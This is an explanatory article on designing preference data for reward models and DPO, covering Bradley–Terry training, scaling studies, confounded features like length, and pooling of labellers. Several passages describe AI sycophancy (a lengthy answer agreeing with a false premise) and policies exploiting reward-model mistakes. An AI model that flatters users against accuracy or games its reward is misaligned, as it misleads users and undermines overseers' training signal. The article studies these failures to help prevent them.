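# Designing preference data by behavioural dimension or by volume in reward and preference training

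## Preference data and two ways of building it

Preference data records judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models use it in post-training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why prediction alone is not enough with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it as true in half of its answers.

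Some tasks need no preference data, because a program can check the answer to a sum or run the tests on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can, because a program returns the same score every time with almost no compute, whereas a learned score has flaws that training can exploit. Most open-ended help can't be checked this way. For example, no program can settle which of two explanations is clearer. People can give an opinion, and Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

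Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it must be. Response A corrects the user in two sentences, saying that nobody can see the wall from the Moon and that it is only a few metres wide. Response B agrees with the user and spends four paragraphs on the wall's enormous width. Response B is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. A labeller reads both responses and picks one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair.

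### Prompts, responses, labels, training

In preference training, someone chooses prompts, a model produces responses, labellers compare them, and a training procedure uses the labels to change the model's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each of these steps for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

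Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's models through its API; labellers wrote a smaller number. About 33,000 prompts went into the comparison data. For each one, the team sampled four to nine responses, mostly from its own models, and asked a labeller to rank them. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers commonly sample from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing patterns. Lambert considers this important for good results but acknowledges that the need for it is not well documented.

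Labellers usually make an overall comparison, judging which response is better without a named criterion. They may have pages of guidance on helpfulness and truthfulness, as OpenAI's labellers did, but each judgement is still recorded as one choice. Many of these choices come from paid workers, ChatGPT users who see two answers side by side, and visitors to Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two models. Many forms offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but most developers keep only which response was preferred. An AI grader, a language model that labels in place of a person, makes large numbers of labels cheap. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies the case in which AI labels outnumber human ones.

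Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and people do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs with their earlier answers hidden, and they chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons. They repeated their first answer 74% of the time when it had been "much better", but only 59% of the time, close to chance, when it had been "slightly better". The exact rates deserve little weight because the group was so small. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many labels reflect no genuine preference, and that developers should find out what their labels measure before considering how to combine them.

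### How labels change a model

Since the same pair can draw different labels, the standard method predicts a probability. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the gap between two such numbers into the chance that a labeller prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

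Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

If the reward model scores the brief correction at 1.5 and the lengthy agreement at 0.5, the gap is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that 73% of labellers will choose the correction. When a labeller does, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. When a labeller chooses the agreement, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly. If 73 of every 100 labellers choose the correction, these pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1, so the gap comes to reflect only how lopsided the vote was. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation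 to Emergence*, adding ten points to both scores would leave every prediction unchanged. A reward score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the language model that will actually answer users. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is

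average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy from before this stage. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards strange responses that the reward model overrates because labellers never judged anything like them.

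Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the maximisation above has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r expresses the reward as β times the log of the ratio between policy and reference probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

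loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)] − β ln[π(other) / π₀(other)])

Each DPO update makes the preferred response more probable and the other less so, with a stronger effect when the policy's implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. DPO needs only the stored pairs, but these stay fixed while the policy changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses reinforcement learning instead so that the reward acts on the policy's own current responses. It scores them with an existing open reward model and uses a public preference dataset only for its prompts.

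### What one label leaves out

Both routes use the same formula, and the labeller's only input to it is which response they preferred. Suppose the labeller picks the brief correction about the wall. They may have picked it because it was true, because they were tired and wanted something short, or because they like an assistant that pushes back. A reward model can lower its loss on this pair by giving more credit to truth, to brevity or to disagreement with the user. A policy that had learned to be brief would cut short explanations that need more length, and one that had learned to disagree would contradict users who were right.

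The opposite label is no easier to interpret, because a labeller might prefer Response B for its length, its agreeableness or, if they share the misconception, its apparent correctness. Zhao makes the same point with a medical question, where a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or concision, or how they would choose between two longer answers. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists honesty, tone, format, length, the labeller's culture and the on-screen interface among the things that a reward model compresses into one number.

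Pairing a long correction with a brief agreement makes the labeller choose between truth and brevity, and the choice shows which mattered more to them. Such pairs may turn up if enough people compare enough responses, or someone may have to write them.

### Collecting by volume, designing by dimension

Collecting preference data by volume means gathering more overall comparisons from ordinary use and relying on their number and variety. Designing it by dimension means building the data around behavioural dimensions. These are named and defined properties of responses, such as truthfulness or verbosity, on which people can compare or rate them.

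| Step | Collecting by volume | Designing by dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | What users ask, roughly as often as they ask it | Prompts that bring out the behaviour, such as questions with a false premise |
| Responses | Two ordinary samples from a model | Two responses that differ on one dimension and as little as possible on others, such as a brief correction and a brief agreement |
| Labels | Which is better? | Which is more truthful? Which is more verbose? |
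| Training | One score, fitted to all the labels | A score for each dimension and a rule for combining them, or one score fitted to pairs whose differences are known |

One argument for volume comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which held that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. The researchers largely let their workers decide what "helpful" meant, and hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. On that view, a list of dimensions is a liability because it omits whatever its writers didn't think of. However, ordinary traffic may contain few examples of the failure a developer most wants to fix, and the responses compared in those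 examples may also differ in many other ways.

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) built their preference data mainly by design in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Their senior experts wrote principles for answers grounded in Islamic ethical and legal traditions, such as separating scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement. The team then devised prompts to test whether existing models kept such distinctions, not to represent what users typically ask. It kept a prompt only if at least one model gave an unacceptable answer, and paired unacceptable answers with ones the experts had written or corrected. Seven experts took about a year to produce about 5,400 pairs, along with 2,800 demonstrations of good answers.

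Adding the pairs made little measurable difference. In a blind test, assessors preferred the model trained on demonstrations and pairs in 28% of judgements and the model trained on demonstrations alone in 21%, a gap that chance could explain. The team did not train a third model on ordinary comparisons, so the result does not show which of the two strategies is better.

Most projects fall between the two extremes, and a project can apply design at only one step. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), only the labelling followed named criteria. The team drew 4,000 prompts from an existing collection and sampled two ordinary responses to each. An AI grader then chose the response that better fitted one principle, picked at random from a written list, and the team used the resulting pairs for DPO. Although Bai and colleagues trusted intuition, even they collected helpfulness and harmlessness as separate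 datasets. NVIDIA's HelpSteer project has gathered both ratings on named attributes and overall preferences.

Naming a dimension doesn't determine whether it should count for or against a response. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asks AI graders which of two responses shows more of each of 87 characteristics, and treats this as a separate question from which response is better. Response B about the wall is clearly more verbose, but someone still has to decide whether verbosity is a fault and how serious it is compared with a false statement.

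Lambert describes building preference pairs from a checkable instruction, such as starting every sentence of a poem about a goldfish with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the instruction and once without it, then stores the poem that follows the instruction as the preferred response, so no labeller has to choose. In the example given, however, Lambert also judged the poem written without the instruction to be worse, so the pair differed in quality as well as obedience.

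### Reward-model accuracy

Whichever way developers build the data, they usually hold some pairs back from training. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks the same way the labellers did. Random guessing scores 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is well below 100% because labellers disagree. If two labellers drawn at random from the same pool agree on 73% of pairs, a reward model can match a single labeller's choices on at most about 84% of them.

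High accuracy means the reward model reproduces the labellers' choices, including their mistakes. If most labellers had preferred the lengthy agreement about the wall, an accurate reward model would score it higher too. Lambert calls accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because developers care about how the policy behaves after training, and the reward model is already a proxy for that.

Bai and colleagues also tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with independently chosen right answers. It ranked 86% of them correctly. Its three confident errors were all failures of honesty. In the worst, a user asks how American presidential elections work, and the reward model scored a fluent, detailed answer with the wrong number of electors far above an admission of not knowing. People wrote that false answer for the test, whereas the training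 pairs contained only model-written text, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the error.

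## What more comparisons improve

More comparisons can improve a reward model by averaging out the mistakes and quirks of individual labellers and by adding prompts and responses that a smaller dataset would miss. In studies of datasets ranging from a few hundred pairs to 15 million, reward models usually kept improving as the data grew, but each improvement took more data than the last. On tests of overall preference, the largest dataset brought no steady gain.

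### Averaging out disagreement

Suppose again that 73% of labellers would prefer the brief correction about the Great Wall. A single label goes against that majority 27% of the time. The majority among three independent labellers goes against it about 18% of the time, and the majority among five about 13%. A lemma in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the general rule. If a share p of the population prefers one response, and m labellers drawn at random each give a label, the average of their labels has

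variance = p(1 − p) / m

When a share p is estimated from n labels, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many labels. With p at 0.73, the typical error is about 14 percentage points for ten labels and about 4 for a hundred.

Developers usually spend their money on labelling new pairs rather than on collecting a hundred labels for one pair, and the reward model averages the labels across similar pairs. A thousand comparisons between a brief correction and a long agreement, each on a different prompt, work roughly like a thousand labels for one pair, because they all push the scores of similar responses in the same directions.

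A small check by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fits this account. On about 320 pairs, the researchers agreed with their paid workers only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model, trained on those workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. Averaging should produce this result, but the model had also been trained earlier on votes from online forums, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

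### Covering more prompts and responses

A reward model trained without any questions that contain a false premise has little basis for scoring answers to them. A larger sample of ordinary traffic will contain more such questions, and more of the ways a response can go wrong.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared adding new prompts with adding more varied responses to the same prompts. They graded reward models by best-of-N: sampling N responses to a prompt and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. More data of either kind improved the kept responses, but new prompts helped more. Well over half of the training data was mathematics and code, so the result may not fully apply to open-ended conversation.

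More data helped much less in the next stage, when Hou and colleagues trained the policy. Its performance rose quickly at first, but further prompts added little even though its reward kept rising. They recommend collecting as much varied data as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the policy.

Coverage also goes out of date, because an improving policy starts to write responses unlike those in the data. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly, probably in part because the data contained few responses that good. They therefore updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected another 22,000 comparisons from the newest versions. Workers preferred the resulting models. New pairs like these add coverage that the same number of older ones would not. However,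 some features are confounded, meaning they occur together so often that their separate effects on preference cannot be told apart, and new pairs help with this only if some of them separate the features.

### What a doubling bought in 2022 and 2023

Bai and colleagues also made one of the earliest estimates of the return on volume. For their helpfulness comparisons they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

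where P is the number of parameters in the reward model (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of comparisons. They do not state the base of the logarithm here, but elsewhere in the paper they put log(64) at about 4.2, which is correct only for the natural logarithm. On that reading, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about one percentage point of accuracy. Ten times as much data adds about 3.5 points. Doubling the size of the model adds only half a point.

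For a model with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives 71.5% accuracy at 80,000 comparisons and 75% at 800,000. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the helpfulness data used for the fit contained about 96,000 comparisons.

The team described the fit as rough, and it worked best on the helpfulness data alone. Accuracy rose less regularly when they added the harmlessness data, for which workers had tried to provoke the model and then picked the more harmful response. They thought this was probably because these conversations were of a distinct kind. On a public dataset of summary comparisons, the pattern differed so sharply between small and large models that they could not offer a simple formula. The rate of one point per doubling therefore describes one dataset and may differ on others.

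Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), lists 1,418,091 comparisons that the company collected, nearly nine times Anthropic's total of about 162,000 a year earlier. Meta's researchers trained reward models on growing amounts of this data as weekly batches arrived, and found that accuracy had "not yet plateaued". They took this as a sign that more labelling would improve accuracy further. However, the later batches also contained responses from newer versions of the chat model, so the trend reflects newer data as well as more of it.

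A reward model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how many near-ties the test contains. Meta's helpfulness reward model ranked only 63% of the company's own helpfulness test pairs correctly, which looks low for so much data. It was right on 81% of the pairs where labellers had called one response "significantly better", but on 55%, barely above chance, where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. The same model scored 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, an easier test because Anthropic had thrown out its workers' weakest preferences.

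Meta's researchers expected a better reward model to translate directly into a better chat model, other things being equal. Hou and colleagues later found a weaker link, as their policies gained considerably less from training than best-of-N sampling with the same reward models suggested they could.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Paid labelling on Meta's scale is expensive, but people on public forums vote on one another's answers for free. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned those votes into preference pairs. Each pair used a question as the prompt and two replies with different net vote totals as the responses, and the reply with more net votes counted as preferred. Nobody had told the voters what to look for, so the data was collected almost purely by volume.

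The team first trained separate versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the version trained on the question-and-answer network StackExchange scored 84%, against 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. The researchers then used an existing reward model to discard the pairs on which it disagreed with the voters. This raised the Quora score to 85% and left the StackExchange score almost unchanged. The smaller, filtered Quora set did better than the full 800,000 pairs, so volume had not averaged out whatever was wrong with the votes. Part of the improvement may come from the new model learning the filtering model's judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also found that almost all the popular open datasets combined did not beat its curated mixture.

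The trials also found little benefit from covering more subjects. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network, and oversampling rare programming topics made little difference. The variety of subjects may matter less than the variety of ways in which the two responses differ, although the trials did not test this.

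For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gathered about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them in a single pass. They tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on tests from outside the forums, and the results followed three patterns.

Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a planted error, misses the point or leaves something out. On these tests, loss fell as a power law in the amount of data at every model size, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. The lengthy agreement about the Great Wall is a flawed response of this type, so these results are the best evidence that more data can train a reward model to score it below a sound one.

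Objective tests have a correct answer, such as a working program or the solution to a mathematics problem. With more data, the smallest model improved on none of the six objective tests. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six, so the benefit of more data depended on having a large enough model.

Subjective tests record which response a judge preferred. The judgments came from Arena votes, trained annotators working on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and GPT-4. On these tests, loss levelled off early or even rose as the data grew, regardless of model size.

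On forum pairs held back from training, the model at first correctly ranked 82% of those in which voters had preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure barely changed after that, while the second rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model had evidently started by favouring longer replies, and training on the minority of pairs in which the shorter reply won gradually made it learn something other than length. A small dataset might contain too few of those pairs to have that effect.

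### Forum votes as a starting point

Wang and colleagues then tested whether training on forum data first helps a developer who has a smaller, more deliberately designed dataset. They trained reward models on three such datasets, starting from either an ordinary language model or WorldPM. The table shows accuracy, adjusted for length and formatting, for the 72-billion-parameter models without WorldPM and then with it.

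| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes on Arena | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Correct against incorrect code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Correct against incorrect mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Polished responses that are wrong or off-topic | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
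| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The smallest dataset, with 7,000 pairs, generally gained most from forum training. On Arena votes, code and mathematics, adding forum training closed more than half the gap between training on those pairs alone and training on 800,000 pairs alone. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this comparison only roughly indicates the value of the forum votes. Safety results were mixed throughout, and the team suspected that WorldPM had become too sensitive to questions that only sound harmful.

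Training on 5 million pairs gave most of the benefit. Increasing this to 10 and 15 million improved scores on the objective tests fairly consistently, while the other scores fluctuated.

The gains also carried over to a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model twice, once against a reward model built on WorldPM and once against one built without it. On the company's internal tests, the WorldPM version scored higher on code (64.5 versus 56.6) and creative writing (78.1 versus 73.5), but only about one point higher on open question answering.

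### Why the subjective tests stood still

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the flat result to style. As training went on, WorldPM's choices depended less on which response was longer or had more formatting. Arena voters and GPT-4 tend to favour longer, more formatted responses. A reward model that stops favouring length will therefore score lower on tests based on their preferences, even if it judges content better.

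To check this, the researchers fitted a second model that predicts each judgement from WorldPM's score and the differences in length and formatting. After this adjustment for style, the largest model beat the middle one on subjective tests, except on the GPT-4 judgements, where it remained slightly behind. More training data still brought no improvement, and the researchers call this an open question. HelpSteer2 is a particular problem for their explanation, because adjusting for style hardly changed its results, yet loss on it did not fall either.

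Two other explanations are plausible. People who choose between responses weigh usefulness, relevance and brevity differently, and their disagreement limits how well any model can predict their choices. The forum voters may also use different criteria from the people and models that judged the tests. StackExchange users value precise technical answers, which may not matter to someone chatting on Arena.

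A further experiment suggests that the grader's instructions affect how long adding training data appears to help. For each test question, WorldPM picked the best of 256 responses, and an AI grader compared its pick with another model's response. WorldPM picked shorter responses as its training data increased. On Arena-Hard, where the grader is told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, scores kept rising until 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the grader is simply told to choose the best output from a human perspective, the largest model's score peaked at 600,000 pairs, about a sixteenth as many. The two sets of instructions also differ in other ways, including how much reasoning they require before a verdict.

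The researchers conclude that better ways of labelling and modelling preferences matter more than additional forum data for progress on subjective judgements. They argue that people do not fully understand their own preferences and that models should learn from natural choices instead of conscious labelling, and they do not recommend careful instructions for labellers. WorldPM's results do not show which kind of label would work better.

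### A square-root-logarithmic law

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the benefit of more comparisons under tighter control. They replaced human judges with a fixed 70-billion-parameter scoring model and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled pairs of responses to prompts from Arena, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They then used each trained model for best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest true reward it reached.

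The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons and the largest 300,000. Every prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the data grew from 2 prompts to 1,000. The experiment therefore measured coverage of new prompts and not the value of relabelling old ones. With M for the number of comparisons, the peak gain closely followed

gain ≈ a + b √(ln M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest reward model this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the two larger models gave clear statistical grounds for preferring the square root.

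The theory behind the law treats preference training as a search for the best of many random draws. It assumes that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with spread σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses and gives no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of those responses suit the prompt at hand, the policy can do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM draws. Because the bell curve thins out quickly at the top, the best of n draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln n), and finding a slightly better response soon takes many times more draws.

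The proof also limits the gain to σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence from the starting model. The lower of the two limits applies, so a huge dataset adds little if the policy stays very close to the starting model. With few comparisons, a developer gains nothing by pushing the policy far from that model, and risks training it to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Returns fall steeply under this law. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add only about 30% of the gain from the first 500-fold increase, from 600 to 300,000. A plain logarithm would give 37%, so uncertainty about the exact curve hardly affects the decision. Both forecasts assume that the trend continues beyond the measured range. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and with full policy training to later work.

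In one version of the experiment, noise was added by drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels. The gains still followed the curve, though less tightly, as one would expect if random errors average out.

An experiment of this design cannot reveal errors that all labellers share, because it uses the scoring model to measure improvement. If that model overrated long, agreeable answers to false claims, a small model that copied the fault would count as an improvement. The accuracy figures from Anthropic and Meta have the same limitation. Reversing labels at random does not reveal shared errors either, because random errors have no common direction. Labellers who believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon all err in the same direction. Adding more of them increases m and reduces the variance, but the average still converges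 on their mistaken preference.

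## What comparisons leave undetermined however many are collected

Averaging many labels does not remove shared misconceptions and can also leave the labellers' preferences undetermined, even if no labeller ever makes a mistake. If the two responses in every pair differ in the same two ways at once, the labels fit several explanations of what the labellers wanted, and those explanations imply different preferences among other responses. Statisticians say that the preferences are not identifiable from such data.

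### Two features that always move together

Take a reward model that scores responses on just two features:

r = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × length

Suppose a reward model scores each response as w₁ times correctness plus w₂ times length, and training has to find the two weights. Correctness is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and length is in hundreds of words. In every pair collected so far, one response is true and the other is false and 100 words shorter. Labellers choose the true, longer response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. The gap in each pair is w₁ + w₂, so training can establish only that the two weights add up to 1.

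In the Great Wall pair, the true response is about 200 words shorter. The gap is w₁ − 2w₂, so its value depends on which weights training happened to produce.

| w₁ | w₂ | Predicted share choosing the true, longer response in the collected pairs | Predicted share choosing the brief correction about the wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
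| 0 | 1 | 73% | 12% |

All four rows have the same loss on the collected pairs and the same accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. A million more such pairs would determine the sum of the weights to about two decimal places without favouring any row. The choice among the rows therefore depends on the training procedure. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally to 0.5, which favours the lengthy agreement. Large networks often learn the easier feature first, and length is much easier to detect than truth. The forum-trained WorldPM models, for instance, favoured longer replies early in training.

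Now suppose the developer collects 100 labels on pairs like the one about the wall, each with a different prompt, and 62 of them favour the correction. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.5, which gives a second equation:

w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ − 2w₂ = 0.5

Subtracting one from the other gives w₂ ≈ 0.17 and w₁ ≈ 0.83, so the labellers cared mostly about truth and gave length a little weight. If only 38 had chosen the correction, both weights would have been 0.5. With 100 labels, the typical error in w₂ is about 0.07, which is small enough to tell these two cases apart. Developers can write such pairs, called contrast pairs, deliberately.

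### When the correlation is strong but not perfect

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. In ordinary regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). To reach the same precision as with uncorrelated features, a developer needs about five times as many pairs at a correlation of 0.9 and about fifty times as many at 0.99.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a more general measure, called connectivity. Its upper bound on a reward model's error is inversely proportional to connectivity. For a model with weighted features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the data varies in the direction where it varies least. For the feature differences in the original pairs above, that eigenvalue is zero,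 so the bound puts no limit on the error. If one pair in twenty resembles the Great Wall pair, the eigenvalue rises to 0.22.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training can reward an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data. When score gaps are small, the weights θ that DPO adds to those of the reference model satisfy

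Σθ = (2/β)μ

Here μ is the average feature difference between the preferred response and the other one, and Σ is the covariance of those differences. Both depend on the data source, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not change them. Length generally gets some weight if preferred responses are longer on average, or if length and correctness are positively correlated.

If labellers choose on correctness alone, however, and exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, the two effects cancel and the equation gives length a weight of zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove a matching result without assuming small gaps. They show that, with unlimited data, training recovers the true choice probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the data whenever the reward model can represent them. An imperfect correlation therefore causes a lasting error only if something else also goes wrong. For instance,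 labellers may like length for its own sake, or the reward model may use length as a stand-in for truth because it cannot distinguish true claims from false ones.

In *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, Moya and colleagues report training a small neural network on simulated preferences and testing it on pairs in which the misleading correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. They also trained a one-billion-parameter language model to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as lobby size, tracked true value. It chose the better hotel 92% of the time while that pattern held, 74% when the pattern disappeared and 64% when it was reversed. The correlation in the hotel data was 0.99, probably far stronger than any link between length and truth in ordinary conversations,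 so accuracy may not fall by as much there.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar ceiling in simulated robot tasks. As the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, standard methods improved only slightly, while a method that also used the reasons for people's choices kept improving.

A small number of well-chosen pairs can correct much of the damage. Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant ways, and pick the winner at random. If two true answers differ by 100 words and each wins half the time, only a weight of zero on length fits the results. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found that adding 500 random ties gave 75% accuracy on a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, while adding the 500 ties on which the model's scores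 differed most gave 92%.

The 100 labelled pairs in the worked example measured how much people valued length. By labelling ties at random, the developer instead imposes a decision that length should not count.

### Pooling people who judge by different criteria

So far we have assumed that all labellers want the same things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when they want different things. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed.

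Preference training provably combines different labellers' comparisons by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a labeller prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With unlimited data, and with every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, so it can rank one response above another that most labellers prefer.

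Suppose labellers also see Response C, which briefly agrees that the wall is visible from the Moon. Sixty percent of them care most about truth, so they rank the brief correction (A) first, then the lengthy agreement (B), then C. The other 40% like agreement and detail, so they rank B first, then C, then A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
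| A, brief correction | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, lengthy agreement | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, brief agreement | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the correction to each alternative, but the lengthy agreement gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the brief agreement. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these percentages puts the lengthy agreement about 0.3 above the correction. The reward model then predicts that 42% of people will choose the correction over the lengthy agreement, when 60% actually do. Without the brief agreement in the data, the correction would have scored higher than the lengthy one.

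Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives labellers a reason to misreport. If the truth-first majority falsely said they preferred C to B, the correction would move to the top.

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the percentages in the table. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases training finds the scores that minimise the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that labellers compare more often. More data makes this fit more precise but does not eliminate the error. In a simulation with preferences that no Bradley–Terry model could match, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points as the data grew from 128 to about 131,000 comparisons. When a Bradley–Terry model could match the preferences, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

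In Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, the Bradley–Terry model fits if, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come from independent sources. They warn that it may fit poorly when pairs are made by editing a bad response into a good one. Many contrast pairs are made this way.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else, training scores omitting the grant higher than mentioning it by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The gap would be the same whether the grant made a small difference to the other 20% or decided whether they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit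 from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples. The ranking does come out right if differences between people affect every response in the same random way, but that condition fails here because the grant matters more to some users than to others.

They tested the effect of pooling by training three reward models on HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Each model scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful response 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping the helpfulness labels was not a solution.

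Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give a range of scores for each response. By these models' estimates, hidden context explained much more of the variation in the pooled data than in either half alone, even though the models were given no indication that the pooled data mixed two questions. Ranking responses by the low end of their range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13% in the better version, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

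### Length and formatting in real datasets

These arguments matter in practice only if real preference data contains strong correlations of this kind. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured two of them in MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair. After removing ties, they had about 31,000 judgements from 227 people. When one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, people preferred the longer one 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). People preferred formatted responses to plain ones at almost exactly the same rate.

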